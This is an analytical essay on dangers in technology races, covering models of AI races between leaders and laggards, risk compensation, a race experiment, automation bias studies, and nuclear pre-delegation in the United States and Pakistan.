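
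A central conclusion of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the danger can fall when the laggard catches up. Its Proposition 2 compares the overall chance that the race ends in disaster when the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1 with the chance when both are at level 2.

| e(1 − σ1) | What the two sides do | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ1 or less | Neither deploys before it has mastered the technology | Neither, because there is no risk |
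| Above 2δ1, up to a threshold τ | The laggard waits, and both deploy the weaker version if it catches up | The tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys at once, at the full risk | The gap |

With the numbers used here, 2δ1 is 0.02 and τ is between 0.02 and 0.15. Under the simplified rule, the boundary would be 0.11. Most writers on races expect the result in the middle row, that a race becomes more dangerous when the laggard catches up. The result in the bottom row is the reason to worry about laggards, and it requires both high enmity and a laggard whose inferior technology has a decent chance of success.

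The proposition holds when the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The full risk must be low enough for a desperate laggard to accept, but high enough that tied rivals prefer the safer version. In the table of outcomes, a tied competitor that switched to the stronger version would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point and its chance of disaster by ten, so it has little reason to switch. The proposition compares the least dangerous outcomes the two sides could settle on, and real rivals may settle on worse ones.

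Stafford and colleagues also found similar results when a disaster harmed only the side that caused it, when more than two competitors took part, and when even level 3 carried some risk.

Stafford and colleagues' model assumes that a laggard can win outright with inferior technology, however good its rival's is. That may be true of a cyberweapon that needs to work only once, but it seems less plausible for a commercial AI model, whose customers can compare it with a better one. If the race instead ended when the laggard gave up, as in Liu's model, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point. In their own model, a laggard with almost no chance of winning behaves fairly safely, becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, and becomes more cautious again once it has caught up.

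*The IAEA Solution* presents a related model in which the size of the gap between leader and laggard also affects whether the laggard will agree to give up one technology in return for the leader's knowledge of others.

### How a safer technology can lead to more risk

Making a technology safer can increase the danger in this model, because people may respond by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. Under the last-chance rule, for example, a laggard at an enmity of 0.6 refuses a full risk of 11 per cent, because that is above its limit of 8.4 per cent. If research cuts the risk to 8 per cent and the chance of harmless failure stays the same, the laggard deploys, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from zero to 8 per cent.

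Stafford and colleagues find the same effect over the whole race. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both sides always deploy their most capable version if the full risk is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back, though both sides still use their most capable version if they are tied. Above 20 per cent, neither needs to deploy while one side is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they are tied. Cutting the full risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

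Once both sides are deploying everything they have, further improvements in safety reduce the overall risk. Bitter enemies reach this point at a lower level of safety because they are more willing to gamble. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a problem among rivals who were holding back. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes a disaster more likely in the model.

### When the leader is the danger

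*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gives the laggard a much smaller part in causing disaster. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while shared knowledge about safety improves at a steady, slower rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more capable firm's system is ahead of that safety knowledge, so a follower adds no risk until it catches up with the leader.

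In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races, so whether the race is dangerous depends on what the leader does. If safety knowledge is close behind, the leader may pause until either the follower or safety knowledge catches up. Once both have caught up, the two firms advance only as fast as safety allows. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

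Whether firms can hold back depends on how risky racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the risk of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both is not an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, either pacing or constant racing can happen.

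In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A firm that has a small lead and is exactly level with safety knowledge has to decide whether to wait for its rival. If the rival responded by slowing down too, both would do better than by racing. If the rival kept racing, the leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by waiting and 0.3448 by racing. The leader expects the rival to keep racing, so it races too, for a gain of about 1.5 per cent.

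Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from *Safety Not Guaranteed* mainly in what makes a system dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone shares safety knowledge and that the danger comes from the most capable system. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the danger comes from how little the deployer knows about its own version. The laggard's technology is no more powerful than the leader's, but the laggard has had less time to understand it. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the possibility that a leader in AI will be the first to build a system nobody can control. Stafford and colleagues' model better fits an army that fields a drone it has barely tested, since a rival's experience with drones does little to help the army's own engineers.

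Other recent models barely address the effects of being ahead or behind. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Whether better-funded firms are more dangerous depends on whether the industry has more or fewer firms than that. A crowded industry can therefore be dangerous even if no firm is behind.

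In an earlier model, having more competitors made the race less reckless. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. They all choose the same level of risk, even if some want the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. If that is right, it may be a mistake to look for the competitor with the riskiest behaviour, because the others will match it.

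Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates how much danger can come from competition among equals. Three identical developers race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra catastrophe risk to the contest for commercial leadership if racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent chance. The rest comes from each developer ignoring the harm it might do to the others. These results depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts, but they illustrate that firms may race to get ahead as well as to avoid falling behind.

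### An experiment with real players

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple version of such a race. The analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, who played as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

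Unsafe moves also earned more points in every round, 2 or 2.4 against 0.6 or 1 for Safe. But they could lead to a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race, though only if the player won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 per cent group who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. A player's unsafe moves never harmed the rival.

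Two registered hypotheses failed, both about risk. The researchers expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for risk to predict their moves, but it didn't. They added the 10 per cent group later. The exploratory findings about falling behind are based on 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

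In one full version of the exploratory analysis, the coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048). This means that being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, which would take a player from a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. The other full version, which leaves out each player's first move, gave a coefficient of −0.238 that was not statistically significant (p = 0.113). This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and the result passed the usual 0.05 threshold only narrowly and in only one version.

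The estimate also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. If a player has just chosen Unsafe and the rival has chosen Safe, adding the relevant terms gives a coefficient of about +0.17. For those players, being behind was associated with slightly less unsafe play.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) in one full version and 0.640 (p = 0.001) in the other. If a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe, seeing the rival choose it would raise that chance to about 65 per cent. Players whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

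The rules of the game make a player's position hard to separate from past behaviour. Both players had the same two moves throughout, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival. A player one step behind had made two fewer unsafe moves. Players who seem to fear falling behind may therefore be responding late to a rival's earlier unsafe moves. For the same reason, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average.

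Another possible explanation is the pay. Losers could not suffer the setback, so a player who had given up on the prize could choose Unsafe, earn at least twice as much per round and risk nothing. A state that fields an untested weapon in a race it expects to lose has no such protection. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game covers only private risk and that their estimates don't establish cause and effect.

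They also built a computer model of the game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. The model reproduced the broad differences between the three groups, although none of its strategies depends on who is ahead.

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is therefore too strong. The data better fit the claim that players copy an unsafe rival. The players who fell behind also weren't laggards in the sense that matters for AI, since they were as able as their opponents and could move at full speed whenever they liked.

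## When risk comes from inexperience or distrust rather than choice

The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model knows exactly how dangerous its technology is, but a real newcomer may not. In the simplified version, a laggard with an enmity of 0.6 refuses to deploy when the chance of disaster is 11 per cent. If its engineers wrongly put that chance at 5 per cent, it deploys and takes a risk it would have refused had it known, which to outsiders looks the same as a deliberate gamble.

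A laggard that underestimates risks through inexperience hasn't chosen riskier automation, because it hasn't lowered its standards. A resulting accident may kill just as many people, but better information could have prevented it. Distrust at home is another possible cause, since a ruler who fears his own officers may hand tasks to machines regardless of what his rivals are doing.

### Sagan and Waltz on new nuclear states

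Political scientists have long debated whether inexperienced countries can manage nuclear weapons safely. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that they could. In his view, a new nuclear state needs only a small arsenal, perhaps ten real weapons and ten dummies, which it could hide and still control. It would also have the necessary expertise, because building a bomb requires highly trained scientists and engineers, and a country that bought bombs would have to hire technicians to look after them. Owners also have "every incentive" to be careful, since accidentally hitting another country could bring retaliation. The first nuclear powers had kept control of crude weapons even when relations between them were at their worst, and Waltz saw no reason why newcomers should do less well.

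Scott Sagan replied that a state's interest in safety doesn't guarantee that its armed forces will act on it. His chapter in a later book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, builds on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that leave little time to correct a mistake and whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands. Sagan added that commanders tend to blame operators because firing someone is easier than changing a procedure, so operators have good reason to hide their mistakes.

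He gave five reasons to expect more accidents in new nuclear states:

- **Money:** Poorer states build cruder weapons and keep them for longer. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN inspector said that a rifle bullet could have set off a bomb of Iraq's design.
- **Secrecy:** A covert programme escapes public scrutiny, and its engineers can't run the full-scale tests that help them develop safety features.
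- **Distance:** Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have very little time to check an alarm, while the superpowers had hours at the start of the Cold War.
- **Delegation:** A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack may pre-delegate the use of nuclear weapons.
- **Unrest:** Rival factions may fight over a weapons base, or officials may rush a test or move warheads in haste.

Sagan also expected the armed forces to have more influence over policy in many of these states, leaving civilians less able to correct bad habits.

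Even if new nuclear states do have more accidents, inexperience may not be the main reason. Of the possible causes, only secrecy and a lack of money clearly make a country less able to build safe weapons. Pre-delegating launch authority is a choice, and experience can't change the fact that a country has a short border with an enemy.

Much of Sagan's evidence comes from the United States, which he chose as a hard test because its forces were professional and under firm civilian control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors. In the same crisis, the air defence command received a false report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a tape of a simulated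 attack.

If American forces had such safety problems, Sagan reasoned, the problems would be more common elsewhere. But the United States had a huge arsenal ready to fire quickly, which made accidents more likely. Some of the new nuclear states had very few weapons, stored their components away from the missiles and aircraft, and had civilian organisations control the warheads. Sagan thought the United States and Russia should become more like them. He expected these states to have safety problems once they deployed assembled weapons, so he and Waltz at least agreed that a small arsenal can be easier to keep safe.

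### The record since

When Sagan wrote, no new nuclear state had suffered a catastrophic nuclear accident. This is weaker evidence for Waltz than it may seem, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). If, to take an invented example, four new nuclear states each had a 1 per cent chance of such an accident every year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of getting through 25 years without one.

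India came close to testing the argument on 9 March 2022, when its air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall, but hurt nobody (DW, *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*). It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*). The Indian government later told a court that the accident could have led to a "warlike situation" (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*).

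India's defence ministry first blamed the accidental firing of a BrahMos missile towards Pakistan on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry then blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the government dismissed them. Two years later, the air force told a court that the missile had fired because its combat connectors were still attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024).

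Both the lapse and the decision to punish the operators fit Sagan's theory, though the inquiry may have been right to blame them. Pakistan's restraint fits Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make governments cautious. The accident is weak evidence about newcomers, because India had been openly nuclear-armed for more than two decades. No one involved chose to take more risk to catch up with a rival, either.

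### Three stages of trust

Horowitz suggests that users' trust in a new technology often passes through three stages. In the first, the automation bias period, they expect more of the technology than it can do, as when drivers follow a phone map off a bridge. The second, the trust gap described earlier, follows when early hopes are disappointed. During the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. In the third stage, calibration, experience brings users' expectations into line with the technology's performance.

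*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* places the greatest danger in the first stage. An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones, so it might make unexpected errors in a real crisis. Officers who trusted it too much might accept a false alarm like the one the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov questioned in 1983.

Horowitz calls the model notional, and not every technology follows it. Expectations of DVD players, for instance, rose roughly in step with the product. An early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Slightly too little trust may be useful in missile warning, because it gives officers a reason to check.

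These stages depend on experience with a technology, so the leader usually reaches the dangerous first stage before anyone else. Trust also depends on how well the software works. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz said that nobody relies much on an algorithm that is no better than a coin toss. People are more likely to stop checking one that is right nine times out of ten. A laggard whose software often fails may therefore trust it less than the leader trusts a better system. The laggard may be in more danger after it buys a good system that its officers have never seen fail.

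### Who trusts AI too much?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. They surveyed 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

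Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They then estimated how likely people with different backgrounds were to change their answer after advice from AI:

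| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. But these figures count every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so they measure all reliance on AI, not just overtrust. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the result for the top of the knowledge scale is based on very few people.

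Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from participants who had done badly in practice rounds. Those with little background in AI were about as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to change a wrong answer to a right one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of such changes were corrections.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to correct and wrong AI advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of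 trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

The cadets knew more about AI, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, cadets were still less likely than the public to follow wrong advice (8.3 per cent against 18.2 per cent). Background in AI had no significant effect of its own, which counts against the idea that a little knowledge makes people overtrust AI. Military training may have helped, but the study can't show that it did, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public.

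The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still going on. Comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. If training produces this habit, a lagging army could teach it without first catching up in AI.

### Learning from the leader's accidents

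A country that adopts a technology late could repeat the leader's mistakes, or study and avoid them. The survey results suggest that newcomers might start out wary and become overconfident as they learn a little. But a late adopter can buy a more mature system and use accidents that happened elsewhere, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, to train its staff.

A lagging military can learn from others' accidents only if it hears about them, and armed forces often have reasons to keep quiet. Sagan found that American commanders learned little even from their own near-accidents in 1962, and repeated many of the same dangerous operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. A foreign military working from incomplete reports may do no better. It could also learn the wrong lesson and reject a useful system because an early version failed.

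### Rulers who distrust their officers

Autocrats have a reason to automate that doesn't depend on their rivals. They often fear a coup, so they promote officers for loyalty and keep power away from anyone who might turn troops against them. Horowitz argues that robotic forces would let a small group of loyalists do work that now requires many pilots and soldiers. Machines could also reduce the number of people in nuclear forces who are able to disobey a launch order. He therefore expects some autocrats to accept more dangerous uses of AI than democratic leaders would.

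Distrust can also make accidents more likely by weakening the armed forces. Sagan argued that officers chosen for loyalty will be less competent at managing nuclear weapons. A distrustful ruler may therefore end up with more automation and fewer people able to run it safely.

The wish for control is also a reason not to automate. Horowitz cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders try to keep a way out of a crisis and the final say over escalation. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would take away both. A common defence against coups is to maintain several armed organisations that can check one another. Centralised robotic forces conflict with this defence, because whoever seized the control centre might command the whole force.

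Saddam Hussein's choices in the 1991 Gulf War don't fit either argument neatly. He feared an attack on Baghdad and gave senior commanders of his Special Security Organization advance authority to fire missiles with biological and chemical warheads at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit the city. Optimists had argued that fear of coups would stop such rulers from delegating, but he delegated anyway, though to people rather than machines. This created a real danger of a mistake. When American aircraft blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, the blast was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington to ask about it.

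China's leaders could have both motives. Horowitz cites Xi Jinping's consolidation of power over the armed forces as an example of an autocrat's distrust. Yet China, like the United States, Britain and France, has said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi agreed on this with President Biden in November 2024. The agreement is consistent with the wish for control, but outsiders can't inspect the software to check that humans are in control, and the agreement doesn't show how much Chinese officers trust AI in conventional operations.

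### Telling the explanations apart

One way to separate these explanations is to ask what would make the laggard behave more safely.

| Reason for the risk | If the laggard catches up | If it learns how dangerous its system is | If its rulers come to trust their officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate gamble | It takes less risk, unless the race is now close | Little changes, because it already knew | Little changes, unless the new rulers mind losing less |
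| Inexperience | Little changes until its staff gain experience | It tests more or waits | Little changes at first, though more openness may help |
| Distrust of officers | It may automate more, because its machines are better | It may choose safer machines, but still avoids relying on officers | It gives officers back some of their authority |

In the simplified race model, the laggard that mistook an 11 per cent risk for 5 per cent would hold back once it learned the truth, while a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 would deploy anyway. Accurate information is therefore a useful test of whether a laggard has misjudged the risk or chosen to accept it. A device that made the system safer would be a poorer test, because a laggard might respond by taking more risk, an effect known as risk compensation. A state that automates because it doubts its second-strike capability might not respond to better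 information or a safer system unless its arsenal also became more secure.

How far a country lags, how experienced it is and how much its government trusts its officers often change together. A country that catches up usually gains experience on the way, and a new government may bring in foreign advisers as well as trust its officers more. Records of what officials knew at the time can therefore be better evidence of why a country took a risk than a change in its accident rate.

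Sagan describes two cases where such evidence exists. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen ordered a test in which a missile carried a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China. He knew the risk but wanted a public success to protect the weapons programme from radicals at home. China lagged behind the superpowers, but Nie took the risk for domestic political reasons.

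In the other case, the United States kept a bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland to confirm whether a Soviet attack had begun. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or Strategic Air Command headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and set off a weapon, which would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack.

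## Tactical nuclear weapons and delegated control in weaker armies

Declassified American records show that in the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, although his government knew the danger of loosening control. One reason was NATO's fear of losing a conventional war in Europe. Pakistan, whose army is much smaller than India's, has faced similar pressure to loosen control since it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. NATO and Pakistan both came to rely on tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield and usually have a short range. These are the best-documented cases of a weaker side being tempted to accept looser control, although the weakness was in troops and tanks, not in nuclear technology.

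### From a weak army to looser control

The pressure builds in five steps:

1. A state expects its army to lose a conventional war against a stronger enemy.
2. It threatens to use nuclear weapons early in such a war, hoping to deter the attack. Political scientists call this posture asymmetric escalation.
3. The enemy may doubt that the state would destroy a city over a limited invasion, since it could lose its own cities in return. The state therefore builds short-range weapons that it could fire at the invading troops.
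4. These weapons have to be near the front to reach their targets. The enemy could capture them, bomb them or cut their communications before an order to fire arrives.
5. To keep the threat believable, the state pre-delegates the decision to fire to officers near the weapons.

A weaker army has more reason to delegate launch authority, as an invented example shows. Suppose that orders from the capital would not arrive in time in 30 per cent of wars, and that delegation carries a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken launch. Suppose also that a mistaken launch is five times as bad as a conventional defeat, and that firing in time would prevent that defeat.

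An army that would otherwise lose half its wars gains from delegation, which avoids 0.15 defeats per war (0.5 × 0.3) but adds an accident risk as bad as 0.1 defeats (0.02 × 5). An army that would otherwise lose only one war in ten avoids just 0.03 defeats for the same accident risk, so it does better to keep control in the capital. Both governments dislike accidents equally. The example makes delegation look better than it is, though, because it leaves out the enemy's nuclear retaliation.

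### Eisenhower's instructions

In the early 1950s, Western planners usually credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions. NATO's members agreed in 1952 to raise 96 but fell far short. Pentagon analysts concluded in the 1960s that many of the Soviet divisions were far below full strength, so the real gap was smaller than NATO had feared. By then the alliance had planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in Central Europe.

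President Eisenhower loosened control of nuclear weapons in stages, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands. The instructions let these commanders use nuclear weapons if an emergency left no time for the president to decide, or if an attack on Washington had killed him.

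Eisenhower's instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on major American forces overseas (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use a nuclear weapon.

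Eisenhower worried about delegating the authority to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require it. He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody could assume the authority by accident, and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them. He also insisted that these commanders not pass the authority down without his approval, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Germany.

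The commanders also had to "make every effort" to consult the president before using nuclear weapons, as far as the survival of their forces allowed, according to documents the National Security Archive later obtained. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, the commanders could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against Soviet territory.

Eisenhower's successors kept his policy of pre-delegation despite objections. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian attack might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that only the president should order retaliation, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out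 attack. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended an updated version of the instructions to Lyndon Johnson, who approved it. The analyst Bruce Blair found signs that pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s.

Three presidents kept the policy after such warnings, so inexperience doesn't explain it. But conventional weakness explains only part of it. The first delegation, in 1956, dealt with bombers that might arrive before anyone could reach the president, and a much stronger army would not have solved that problem. The United States was also ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons when it loosened control over them.

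### Coded locks

A second problem was that allied forces held many of the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Kennedy's officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged soldier might fire one. Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until his officials had a plan to secure them.

Kennedy's answer was a coded lock, later known as a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. On 6 June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four things a lock might do:

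- stop a single deranged person from firing the weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- make the weapon useless to anyone who captured it

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably achieve the first and would discourage unauthorised use by troops. Making a captured weapon useless needed more research, for example into a mechanism that would destroy the weapon if someone tampered with it.

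Engineers proposed an electromechanical lock for most bombs and for the longer-range missiles. For short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells, crews would keep a separate arming plug in a safe that could destroy its contents. The plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for a few soldiers to fire from a tripod or a jeep, because it was too small for the available hardware. It was also the weapon most exposed to capture, since troops might have to use it close to the enemy.

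The whole programme would cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected engineers to finish it by August 1964. Locks let an officer keep a weapon near the front without being able to fire it alone, so NATO could tighten control without first matching the Soviet army.

The locks did not determine who would hold the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could have it, including the American custodian with a unit in the field, which would restore the earlier readiness and risks. A president could keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it in a crisis. The locks also left the senior commanders' advance authority in place. The Stimson Center's *The Folly of Tactical Nuclear Weapons* reports that the American army later came to regard using tactical nuclear weapons in a land battle as folly.

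### Cold Start and the Nasr missile

After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian army moved to the Pakistani border so slowly that Pakistan had time to prepare and other governments had time to intervene. Indian planners responded with a doctrine nicknamed Cold Start. *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016) describes a version in which up to eight armoured brigades would advance as far as 50 kilometres into Pakistan but stop short of provoking it to use nuclear weapons.

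In April 2011 Pakistan tested Nasr, a mobile missile that can carry a small nuclear warhead 60 to 70 kilometres. Khalid Kidwai, the longtime head of Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, said it would "pour cold water on Cold Start", India's plan for a rapid, limited invasion. An Indian general might have assumed that Pakistan would not destroy Delhi over a 50-kilometre advance, but would now have to worry about a nuclear strike on the advancing brigades.

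In *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), the political scientist Vipin Narang argued that asymmetric escalation might be the best deterrent available to Pakistan but made its weapons harder to control. His International Security policy brief, *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, explains that the army has to give weapons, and some authority over them, to the officers who would fire them in order to make early nuclear use believable. Narang thought any locks on the weapons were probably weak enough for those officers to bypass, because Pakistan could not rely on its communications to deliver a code in wartime. An Indian government would then have to fear both a launch ordered from the top and one by an officer acting without orders.

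This makes poor control part of the deterrent. It may also attract terrorists, because Pakistan's weapons are easier to steal when a crisis leads it to move them out of storage. Narang predicted that Cold Start would push Pakistan towards keeping its weapons permanently ready to fire. The introduction of Nasr fits his prediction, but there is no public evidence that Pakistan keeps its weapons permanently ready to fire.

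Pakistani officials deny that they have loosened control. They say the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and service chiefs under the prime minister, will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. They have also said they will not station Nasr at the front in peacetime or delegate its use to field commanders. Warheads stay in guarded storage, separately from the missiles.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a former Pakistani brigadier, thinks this arrangement would come under severe strain in a war. He sets out three options in Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*:

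| What Pakistan could do in a crisis | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Send out assembled weapons, with instructions for officers who lose contact | The weapons are ready and harder to destroy | Accidents or unauthorised launches |
| Send out the parts separately and assemble them on orders | Officers can't fire by mistake | The weapons may not be ready after a surprise attack |
| Leave everything in storage | The most stable choice | The threat to use them becomes less believable |

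Khan considers the second option highly unlikely and expects that a government facing an invasion would care more about being able to fire than about preventing a mistake. He thinks Pakistan would probably adopt "partial pre-delegation", in which officers holding the weapons follow standing instructions if communications fail. This is narrower than a general permission to fire, but it would apply when nobody in the capital could correct a misunderstanding.

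Pakistani analyst Zafar Nawaz Jaspal wants field commanders to control Pakistan's tactical nuclear missiles because he thinks the threat would otherwise lack credibility. Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier who once worked in the nuclear planning staff, expects tactical weapons to create pressure to delegate launch authority in advance. He considers them unnecessary because he thinks Pakistan's existing arsenal had already deterred India in 2002 and 2008. *Pakistan's Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Tasleem, 2016) describes a mismatch between a policy that might require early nuclear use and an arsenal that officially stays disassembled.

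Pakistan's Nasr missile might not stop an invasion. The physicists Pervez Hoodbhoy, A. H. Nayyar and Zia Mian argue that a small nuclear explosion would destroy only a few of an invading army's tanks. If they are right, Pakistan would be accepting the dangers of delegation for little military gain. Supporters of Nasr can answer that it only has to make an invasion look too risky, which doesn't require India to be certain what would happen.

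The evidence that Pakistan would delegate is therefore mainly informed reasoning about its incentives, which is much weaker than the American documents. Official assurances are not strong evidence either. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that American commanders had any advance authority to use nuclear weapons, although in March he had approved instructions that gave it to them.

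### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan with aircraft and missiles, Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and on 10 May Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* reports that the conflict also involved drones, cyber attacks and naval manoeuvres.

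In 2010 Narang described limited Indian retaliation as militarily futile and anything larger as "off the table". India has since shown that it will strike across the border. Dawn's *27 years after Chagai* (2025), a Pakistani analysis, concludes that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal has prevented full-scale war but not India's growing use of limited strikes. Pakistan's Nasr missile was designed to stop tank columns, so it could do little about strikes by missiles launched from hundreds of kilometres away.

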